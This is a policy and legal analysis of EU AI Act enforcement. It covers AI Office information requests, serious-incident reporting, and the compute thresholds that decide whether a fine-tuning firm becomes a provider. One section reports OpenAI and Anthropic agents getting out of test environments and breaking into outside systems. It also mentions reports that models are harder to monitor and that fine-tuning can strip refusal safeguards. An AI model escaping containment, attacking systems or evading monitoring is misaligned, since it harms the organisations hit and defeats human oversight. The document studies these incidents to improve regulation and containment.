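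Sending a large round of requests takes far less work than processing the replies. If 30 companies each sent 200 pages, the Office would have 6,000 pages to read before it asked any follow-up questions. It can deal with missing training summaries quickly, because it only has to check whether a summary is public. Assessing security takes longer, because an analyst has to judge whether the measures would stop a capable attacker.

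Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, argues that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office's conduct in its first few months will probably shape expectations for years. The Office's August requests went to a wider group of companies, but the extra questions for models with systemic risk partly reflect the same priority. Because the Office has so few specialists, it should spend most of their time on the answers to those questions and handle the missing summaries with standard letters and short deadlines.

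The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines may take a while. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks the proceedings still changed how seriously platforms took the law. A company that has not been fined by mid-2027 will therefore have little evidence that the AI Office is weak.

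### How far supervision depends on companies' own statements

At this stage, the Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. The companies decided which records to consult and how to describe them when answering the questions it chose in August. A false answer can lead to a large fine, but only if somebody discovers it.

The Office also has less power to search for evidence about models than about AI systems. Under Article 75a, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when investigating a system the Office supervises. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such powers for models. The Office could inspect OpenAI's European offices over ChatGPT, and Article 75a lets it use what it finds for the purposes of the whole AI Act, which appears to include the rules on models. But it must state the subject of the inspection, and OpenAI would have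 good grounds to object if ChatGPT were only a pretext. The most important records on a model's training may also be in California, where an inspection in Dublin could not reach them.

The Office can check some of what companies tell it. It can test a model itself, and several of the August questions concern facts that people outside the company know. If a company says it gave an evaluator four weeks with the least restricted version of its model, the Office can ask the evaluator. If the company says it acted on every recommendation, the evaluator's report lists those recommendations. Downstream providers know whether they received usable documentation, and anybody can check whether a training summary is online.

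Protection against theft is much harder to verify from outside. Customers and most evaluators cannot see who has access to the weights, and they cannot find out by testing the model's outputs. To check what a company says about its protections, the Office should ask for dated access logs and the full reports of outside security audits, then interview the auditors about what the company did not let them examine.

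## Agents that left their test environments: OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The AI Office received its enforcement powers days later, and these incidents may lead to its first formal case against named companies. They also raise the question of whether the Act's rules apply to a model that a company is still testing, which the Act does not make clear.

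OpenAI's agents got past the protections of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Several hundred agents were involved, according to KultureGeek (2026), a French technology site.

Anthropic announced its incidents on 30 July. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of its Claude model had entered the systems of three unnamed organisations. The tests were meant to run in a simulated environment, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, gave the models real internet access. Anthropic maintains that Claude did not escape or deliberately try to.

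A stronger barrier might have stopped OpenAI's agents, whereas Anthropic needed someone to notice that its barrier was missing.

### The Commission's response

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. On 31 July, an official said the Commission would "see also if we need to follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

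The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

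The experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The number of unreported incidents is unknown, but Anthropic's disclosure makes the warning about them plausible, because the company found its own cases by reviewing past tests.

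In October, cash.ch and Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient. The Office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

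At least some of the questions probably did not result from the panel's advice, although Punto Informatico presents the requests that way. The subjects Virkkunen listed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were already in the August requests.

The Commission then asked more specifically how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests in all and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November.

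On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of that date, the Commission had not announced proceedings or found that either company broke the law. Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but would not itself be a finding that the companies broke the law.

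Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge EU leaders to support full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims. The Office would need that capacity in these cases because much of the evidence is in the companies' own logs.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

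Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models and systems "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by Apollo Research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents that escape during a test.

Much of the AI Act's text supports him. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and under Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

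Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. An accident during a simulated test does not fit that definition, even though the agents reached the real world.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, also think the Act does not cover testing. They want new legislation to close what they regard as a dangerous gap, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). Their opinion does not bind a court, but it is awkward for the Commission that a negotiator of the law believes the Commission lacks this power.

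#### The whole lifecycle

The best argument that providers have duties before release comes from Article 55, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Recital 114 calls for measures along the model's entire lifecycle, and Recital 115, on Mishcon de Reya's site, covers cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". If no duty existed before release, these references to development would lose much of their meaning, though they would still cover a danger that arises in development and appears later, such as a flaw in the training data.

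Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but an unreleased research model may not meet that definition. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates the question of whether the Act covers an unreleased model from what a provider must do before releasing a model it does cover. The lifecycle wording helps mainly with the second question.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to let the Office review a model's development once the company releases it. The company would then have to show that it managed the risks throughout development, including during tests. This reading gives every provision some effect, but it oddly means that a company would have to answer for an escape during testing only if it went on to release the model.

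OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, whose safety and security chapter explicitly covers development before release. That makes it harder for them to argue that they had no reason to control the risks of a test. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, and the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the Act.

#### Effects on the EU market

The Commission takes a position between these two. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also told AFP on the record that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market.

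This position is practical because it leaves ordinary research alone and lets the Commission act when Europeans suffer harm, but it has less support in the text. Article 2(8) depends on when the activity happens and does not mention its effects. A model reaches the market when a company supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anybody. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

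In the virus comparison, laboratory safety rules have to apply before the virus gets out, because they are meant to keep it in. If the Act applied only once a model escaped, the Commission could demand a report and repairs but would struggle to penalise the careless preparation that caused the escape. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To prove that, the Commission would have to rely on the lifecycle reading or show that the model was already on the market.

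The official's words don't fit the Anthropic case well, because the company denies that its models escaped. Regnier's phrase "loss of control" may fit better. The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU, and Anthropic has not said where the three organisations are.

#### Internal use before release

The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* sets out competing readings of the Act's rules for models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

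Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote his paper for this commentary, though it had not yet gone through review. He argues that the Act can apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Under Article 3, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. A coding agent that employees in Dublin use for their daily work could therefore bring its model under the Act before any customer has seen it. Article 2(8) would then not exempt later tests of that model.

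This argument faces two obstacles. Recital 97 releases providers from their duties if they use a model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.

Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly because a model that a company also intends to sell has more than one purpose. He compares the Act with EU chemicals law, which describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions, in quantities below one tonne a year, and treats product development separately. The two laws regulate very different things, but under a similar test, a company whose agents reached the internet would struggle to describe its conditions as controlled.

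Under his argument, the Act still does not cover ordinary testing of a model that nobody has yet used for real work. The argument helps the Commission only if the companies had already used these models for real work in the EU. OpenAI has admitted that outsiders finished testing a model only after a period of broad internal use, but it is unclear from this admission which model it was or whether staff in Europe used it.

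| The model's status when the test took place | Does Article 2(8) exempt the test? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | No |
| A new version of a model on the EU market | Probably not, because the Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same large training run as the same model |
| Unreleased, but staff in the EU use it for real work | Disputed, with a reasonable argument that it does not |
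| Used only for research and tests | Yes on the text, though the Commission disagrees if the test affects the EU market |

The Commission therefore needs to establish the status of each model on the date of each test. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but this may not be true of every model. One of them was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available to a limited number of partners by the end of July. Anthropic could hardly call Mythos 5 an unreleased research model if some of those partners were in the EU, but it would have a much better argument if they were all in the United States.

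#### Whether the Commission could fine the companies for July

The Commission may also have difficulty fining the companies for these incidents. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but Article 101, which allows fines, began to apply only on 2 August 2026, after the companies had disclosed the incidents. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the offence, and the courts apply this principle to large administrative fines as well as criminal ones.

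To impose a fine, the Commission would probably have to identify a breach that continued after that date, such as a flawed risk assessment the company had not corrected or an incident report it still had not sent. The question about how the companies have changed their practices is therefore one of the most important in the requests, because a company that made thorough changes in July would have a much stronger defence than one that waited for the Commission's letter.

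### What a company must report, and when

The Commission has published a template for the serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires from providers of models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that thinks the Act does not cover its tests can report an incident and reserve its legal position.

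The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Commitment 9 of the Code applies the idea to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

The Code also gives specific deadlines, which apply save in exceptional circumstances.

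| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, even by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

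A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because authorities can still limit a cyberattack or a power failure if they hear about it quickly, while it can take longer to establish whether a model contributed to somebody's death. Article 73 of the Act sets the same periods of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems, and the Code adds the five-day deadline. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on Article 73, but the draft explicitly excludes the reporting duty of model providers, who must rely on the Code and the template.

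A company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If the Code set only deadlines, a company would therefore benefit from never checking its logs. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in media reports and research, and to make it easier for users and downstream companies to report them. Given what Anthropic found, regular checks of old test logs would be a sensible addition.

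The first report covers the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also includes the company's response so far and its recommendations to the authorities. If some information is missing, the company notes the gap and sends the report anyway. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and any related near-misses. The company keeps records for at least five years.

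An escape that harms nobody would not normally meet the definition. The company should still investigate it, because the findings may require an update to the Model Report.

### An invented escape, hour by hour

The invented company from the earlier timeline released its first model on 1 June 2027. In October, it hires a contractor to test how well a new version can carry out cyberattacks with most safeguards switched off. The company treats the new version as part of a model already on the market, so it assumes the Act applies.

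| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 October, 22:10 | Security engineer on duty | Sees test traffic outside the permitted network, stops the run and disconnects the environment |
| 22:30 | Security engineer on duty | Saves the logs and tells the contractor to preserve its machines as they are |
| 23:00 | Vice president for the Safety and Security Framework | Takes charge and suspends other tests with the same set-up |
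| Tuesday, 02:00 | Security team | Discovers that an agent entered a Dutch logistics company's server and copied customer records |
| 02:30 | Head of security | Phones the logistics company with the times and the affected files |
| 08:00 | General counsel | Classifies the event as a cyberattack, but prepares for the two-day deadline in case it has disrupted a port |
| 09:00 | Chief executive | Informs the director responsible for systemic risk and approves a plan for telling the public |
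| Wednesday, 16:00 | Logistics company | Confirms that its deliveries and the port are working normally |
| Friday 8 October | General counsel and vice president | Send the first report to the AI Office and the relevant Dutch authority |
| Friday 5 November | Vice president | Sends an update, because the investigation continues |
| Monday 22 November | Security team and head of research | Complete the repairs and resolve the incident |
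| By 21 January 2028 | Vice president | Sends the final report with the root cause |

The start of the five-day period is debatable. The engineer knew at 22:10 on Monday that the agent had left the permitted network, but the company didn't know until 02:00 on Tuesday that it had attacked somebody. Counting from Monday gives a deadline of Saturday 9 October, and counting from Tuesday gives Sunday. The company reports on Friday, which meets both deadlines and avoids a weekend submission.

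The call to the logistics company is more urgent than the report to the AI Office. The company can't protect its customers until it knows about the attack, and EU data protection law normally gives it 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its own regulator. If the developer waited for its lawyers to finish the first report, the logistics company would not learn of the attack for more than three days.

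The investigation depends on the head of research's engineers, who understand the agent best, but it may also reveal that she approved a poorly planned test. She should therefore provide the engineers and comment on the technical findings, while the vice president decides what goes into the report.

### Assessing the risk of the test itself

A cyber test can be more dangerous than ordinary use of a model, because the testers may switch off safeguards, give the model tools and tell it to attack a target. If the test environment fails to contain the model, there may be nothing else to stop it. When companies assess a model's risks, however, they often concentrate on what customers could do with it after release.

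The model under test may also be more capable than anything the company sells. Pistillo notes that companies tend to use their most capable models internally, and that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release. The AI Act does not expressly cover internal use, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have good reason to carry out the assessment even if the Commission loses the argument about Article 2(8).

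A company does not need a full Model Report for each test. For a test like the one in the example, a few pages could cover what the agent could reach if the barrier failed, whether the test needs any internet connection, how many agents will run at once, and who will watch them. The company should also record how it tested the barrier, because before July both companies would have said that their environments were isolated. Somebody outside the research department should approve the document before the run starts.

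More dangerous tests need stronger controls. A company might let a weak model run overnight with automatic monitoring but allow a model that can find unknown software flaws to run only while a security engineer is on duty. This would slow research and cost money. Some researchers will reasonably object that nobody can know in advance how strict the controls should be, because the tests are meant to discover dangerous abilities. In that case the company should start with strict controls and relax them after it sees the first results.

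### Checking the contractor's work

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Article 55 places the duties on the provider, so hiring a contractor does not transfer legal responsibility, although the provider may be able to claim compensation under the contract. If each assumes the other has closed the internet connection, the provider will have to explain why neither checked.

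The contract should name the person who sets up the network and a different person who checks it. Before each test, the provider and the contractor can both confirm that the environment cannot reach an outside address. The contract should also require the contractor to report any unexpected connection within an hour, keep its logs, and stop the test if the provider asks. Small contractors may find these conditions burdensome, but one that cannot meet them should not run a dangerous model on its own equipment.

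These controls must not let the provider store or analyse an outside evaluator's tests without permission, so the evaluator keeps control of its questions and conclusions. The provider can still monitor where network traffic goes and see when an agent connects to something it should not.

### Authority to stop a run

In the example, the damage was limited because the engineer on duty stopped the run without asking for approval. If she had needed approval from the head of research, who may have been asleep, the agent would have had more time to do damage. A company should give whoever is on duty, including at the contractor, written authority to stop a run and a working control for doing so.

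Stopping a long run can waste a lot of expensive computing time and delay a launch. An engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for more evidence, and if a company never has false alarms, its engineers may be waiting too long. Managers should therefore treat unnecessary stops as a normal part of testing.

Human monitoring will not be enough when hundreds of agents run at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The environment should disconnect automatically when an agent contacts an unapproved address, and a person should be on duty to handle cases the automatic system misses. Monitoring will become harder if the reports behind the Commission's question are right that new models are more difficult to follow. A company that cannot understand what its agents are doing should run fewer of them or give them fewer tools.

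Restarting a run requires more care than stopping it. The head of research has an interest in the results, so the executive who monitors systemic risk should decide when the test can continue, after reading a written explanation of what went wrong. The company can rehearse this procedure by setting off an unannounced alarm during a harmless test at night and timing how long someone takes to stop the run.

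## A company that fine-tunes another company's model

OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves trained the models that got out of their tests, so they were clearly the providers. It is harder to say who is responsible when one company trains a model and another changes it.

A hypothetical firm in Helsinki with 60 employees downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and fine-tunes it by training it further on new data. The new version works better in European languages, and the firm sells it to other companies. This makes the firm a downstream modifier. Whether it also becomes a provider depends mainly on how much computing power it used for fine-tuning.

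### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not define when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

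The rule applies only when a company trains the model independently of its original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that, under the guidelines, later training by the original provider or on its behalf never creates a new model.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. A customer of such a service could therefore argue that the original provider made the modification. The Helsinki firm could not make that argument, because it has the weights on its own computers.

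The guidelines appear not to have changed since July 2025. On 1 May 2026, the European Commission's publication page still dated them 18 July 2025 and listed no revision, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* cited the same version in June. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the same threshold for general-purpose models, so those dates are probably wrong. The Commission plans regular reviews, so a firm should check for a new version before it starts a large training run.

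### Three calculations

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The Helsinki firm becomes a provider only if its fine-tuning takes more than a third of that, or 10^25 operations. Its fine-tuning takes 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.7 percent of the original, so the firm does not become a provider. It would have to do more than 50 times as much training to become one.

At six operations per parameter for each token, the firm's fine-tuning covers about 83 billion tokens, while crossing the threshold would take more than 4 trillion. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the fine-tuning needs roughly 112,000 chip-hours, and crossing the threshold needs 5.6 million. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about €225,000 and crossing the threshold about €11 million, so a firm of 60 people is unlikely to cross it by accident.

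The 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model applies to a model's whole training, not to a modification, so it does not apply to the firm's fine-tuning, even though 2 × 10^23 is above it.

In the second calculation, the firm starts with a smaller model that has 10 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. A third of that is 1.6 × 10^23. Fine-tuning with the same 2 × 10^23 operations now exceeds that threshold, at 42 percent of the original training compute, so the firm becomes a provider.

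On the smaller model, those operations are enough to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as on the larger model. The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because training on the same data takes more computing power on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore cover light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

In the third calculation, the firm does not know how much computing power the original model took and cannot estimate it, so it uses one of the guidelines' two fallback thresholds. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The firm's 2 × 10^23 operations are far below the first threshold but about six times the second.

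| Original model | Training of the original | Line for the modifier | Modification | Is the firm a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | No |
| Small, without systemic risk | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 | No |
| Without systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |

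The fallback threshold for ordinary models can be very strict. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the actual threshold would be 10^24, about 30 times higher than the fallback. The firm therefore has good reason to look for the original model's training compute. It can usually estimate this for an open-weight model, because it can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of training tokens.

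The guidelines accept an estimate of computing power that the company, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size can change whether a firm near the threshold counts as a provider. If a firm estimates that its modification used 30 percent as much computing power as the original model, but the original took 30 percent less than the firm thought, the true share is 43 percent. A firm this close to the threshold should prepare to be a provider, or ask the AI Office.

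### Which operations count

The guidelines define an ordinary model's training compute as only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. For a model with systemic risk, training compute is a cumulative total that also includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If the firm fine-tunes such a model by generating 100 sample answers and training on the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100.

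The cumulative total excludes tests of the finished model and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the firm discards. The same project can therefore produce two different totals depending on the original model's class, so the firm should find out the class before it starts counting.

### A modifier's duties for an ordinary model

If the firm crosses the line with an ordinary model, it takes on the duties in Article 53, but only for its own modification:

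- Its technical documentation describes the changes it made.
- It gives the same kind of information to companies that build on its version.
- Its copyright policy covers the data it added.
- Its public training summary covers that data too.

A firm from outside the EU that modifies a model must also appoint a representative. The firm may be exempt from the first two duties if it releases its version as open source.

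The limit comes from Recital 109 of the Act, which gives the example of a modifier adding information to the existing documentation. The European Commission presents the limit as a way to support innovation. It is also practical, because the Helsinki firm does not know how the original developer collected its data and could not write a reliable account of it. The original provider has the same duties for its own work on the model, so the two sets of documents together should cover the whole model.

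That arrangement fails if the original documents do not exist. Meta, for example, has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1 405B. A firm that modified it heavily enough in 2026 to create a new model would probably have to comply at once, since the new model was not on the market before August 2025. The firm would be adding to documentation that Meta may not have finished.

### When the original model has systemic risk

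The Helsinki firm would cross the threshold for the large model if it used more than 10^25 operations. Suppose it uses 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission would then presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities like the original, and the firm would be the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. In the notification, the firm would state the computing power to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

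The firm also takes on the Article 55 duties on systemic risk. The guidelines spell out only for Article 53 that a modifier's duties are limited to the modification, although Orrick summarises modifiers' duties in general that way. The limit would be hard to apply to Article 55, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons measures the whole model and cannot separate what the firm added from what was already there. The original provider's results could show the firm where to focus its tests, but it would still have to test its own version.

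The firm can contest the classification by showing, for example with benchmark results, that its version is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot cite its safeguards as grounds, because the Commission considers that a model still has these risks even when good safeguards reduce them.

A modification can also move an ordinary model into the systemic-risk class. If the original took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and the modification took 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The modification is 38 percent of the original, so the firm is a provider with the extra duties that apply to that class.

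If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification 2 × 10^24, the total is the same, but the modification used only 22 percent as much compute as the original. The one-third rule would not make the firm a provider, even though the model is now above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The firm could still have a provider's duties, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the Commission could argue that crossing a threshold in the Act is itself a significant change.

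### Cheap changes that matter and expensive ones that don't

Fine-tuning the large model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of what the one-third rule requires. If the examples show the model answering dangerous requests that it used to refuse, this can undo much of its training to refuse. A small, well-chosen set of data on cyberattacks could also make the model more dangerous with very little compute.

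A firm can also cross the threshold while changing the model very little. The Helsinki firm does so when it trains the small model on 3.3 trillion tokens, even if the only result is better grammar in Danish and Greek.

The computing-power rule suits the duties on copyright and training data much better than those on systemic risk. A large training run normally uses a lot of new data, so authors have an interest in a copyright policy and a training summary even if the model is no more dangerous than before. But fine-tuning on a small amount of data, which takes little computing power, can remove a model's safeguards.

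The guidelines leave room to deal with this. The legal test is whether a change is significant, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission intends to assess this case by case. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could therefore become a provider even if the modification falls far below the one-third threshold. But in its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats that threshold as the test itself and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A modifier could quote that answer in its defence, so the Commission should correct it.

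### Alternatives to counting operations

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) to sort modifications by kind. They regard system prompts, minor fine-tuning and letting a model look things up in a set of documents as insubstantial. Substantial modifications include heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking.

This approach usefully covers the removal of safeguards, however much compute that takes. But the distinction between minor and substantial fine-tuning mostly restates the question it is meant to answer. Training on human feedback can also be harmless, for example when a firm uses it to make a chatbot more polite.

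The Act's rules on changes to AI systems are based on the result of the change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party may become a system's provider if it modifies the system in a way that makes it high-risk. This approach works for systems because the Act lists the high-risk uses, but the Act has no similar list of dangerous model capabilities.

Capability tests would address the problem most directly. The firm would run the same tests on the original model and its modified version, and would count as a provider if the difference was large enough. However, good tests require experts, who are scarce, and the firm would learn its legal status only after it had paid for the modification.

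The Commission uses computing power instead mainly because it is simple. It wanted criteria that many companies, including small ones, could check easily. When the Commission published the guidelines, a spokesperson called the related test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly described the 10^25 threshold as the most concrete of the Act's ways to identify systemic risk.

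The Commission accepts that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability and that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. It expects more to do so as companies spend more on modification, and it may change its approach.

A sensible compromise would keep the number and add a short list of changes that always count. For models with systemic risk, the list could include deliberately removing safeguards and training on data chosen to add a dangerous capability. A modifier knows when it is making these changes, so it would not need an expensive test. The list would miss safeguards that a firm weakens by accident, but a short test of the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning would often reveal that.

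### Who answers when nobody crosses the line

If the original model has systemic risk, its provider remains responsible for assessing and reducing that risk. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of many smaller ones. A company that publishes a model's weights knows that some people will try to remove the safeguards, and it can do little about the copies after release, so it should test the model without safeguards beforehand.

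If the original is an ordinary model, no company has Article 55 duties for the modified version. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* cites Holtman and Chin (2025) on the uncertainty over whether some modified models are regulated at all. The Commission could designate a dangerous version as a model with systemic risk, or argue that the modifier had made a significant change. Either way, it would first have to learn that the version existed and who had made it, which could be difficult if somebody had uploaded it anonymously.

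The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a company that modifies a model can still be liable for damage under other laws, even if it is not a provider under the guidelines. If it builds a product on the modified model, it may also have duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

### Distillation, merging and chains of modifiers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the Helsinki firm uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a new 20-billion-parameter model on them. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Generating the text takes about 1.6 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The operations used to generate the text count towards the systemic-risk threshold if the firm keeps the text private, but the 3 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher do not.

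The total of about 1.8 × 10^24 is well below 10^25, although the student may have learned some of the teacher's dangerous abilities. The one-third rule does not seem to apply, because the firm has not changed the teacher's weights. The firm has developed its own model, above the threshold of 10^23, so it has the full Article 53 duties. If it had started from an existing small model, it would be modifying that model and the one-third rule would apply.

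The outcome differs when the original provider distils its own model, because the guidelines appear to treat the distilled version as part of the same model. The same small model could therefore carry systemic-risk duties if the original provider made it, but not if another company did.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no computing power. Suppose two firms have each fine-tuned the same original model, which took 7 × 10^24 operations to train. One added 2 × 10^24 and the other 1.5 × 10^24, so neither used a third of the original's computation. Another firm then merges the two versions. The guidelines include the training behind all the combined weights in the cumulative total. Even if the shared original counts only once, that total is 1.05 × 10^25, which puts the merged model above the systemic-risk threshold.

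The guidelines do not explain how the one-third rule applies to the firm that merged the two fine-tuned models. The merge itself used almost no computing power, but the two rounds of fine-tuning together used half as much as training the original model. Counting the fine-tuning fits better with the way the guidelines calculate the total. A firm that plans such a merge should ask the AI Office first.

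The guidelines also don't cover models modified by several firms in succession. Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations, one firm adds 8 × 10^23, and a second firm adds the same amount to that modified version. The second firm's share is 27 percent of the operations used for the original model, or 21 percent of those used for the version it received, so it is below the threshold on either basis. Neither firm is a provider, although together they have added 53 percent to the original total.

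The guidelines don't clearly support adding one independent firm's fine-tuning to another's, and it would be unfair to hold the last firm responsible for training it knew nothing about. But a single firm that fine-tunes a model in several stages should add the stages together, since otherwise any firm could avoid the rule by splitting up its training.

### Records a modifier should keep

A firm below the threshold has no duty under Article 53 to document its modification, but it may later have to show why it thought it was not a provider. The guidelines call for providers to document the assumptions, method and uncertainties behind their estimates. A firm that modifies a model should do the same.

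| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the original, its source, licence and release date | Which model the firm modified |
| The original's parameters, training tokens and published computing power, with copies of the sources | How the firm calculated one third, or why it used a fallback |
| The original's class on the date of the modification | Which fallback and which definition of training compute applied |
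| Chips, hours, use of capacity and tokens for every training run | The size of the modification, added up over all stages |
| Synthetic data, including discarded samples, and the model that generated it | What belongs in the cumulative total |
| Sources of new data and any copyright reservations | The basis for a copyright policy and training summary |
| Earlier modifications and merged models, as far as the firm can trace them | The model's history |
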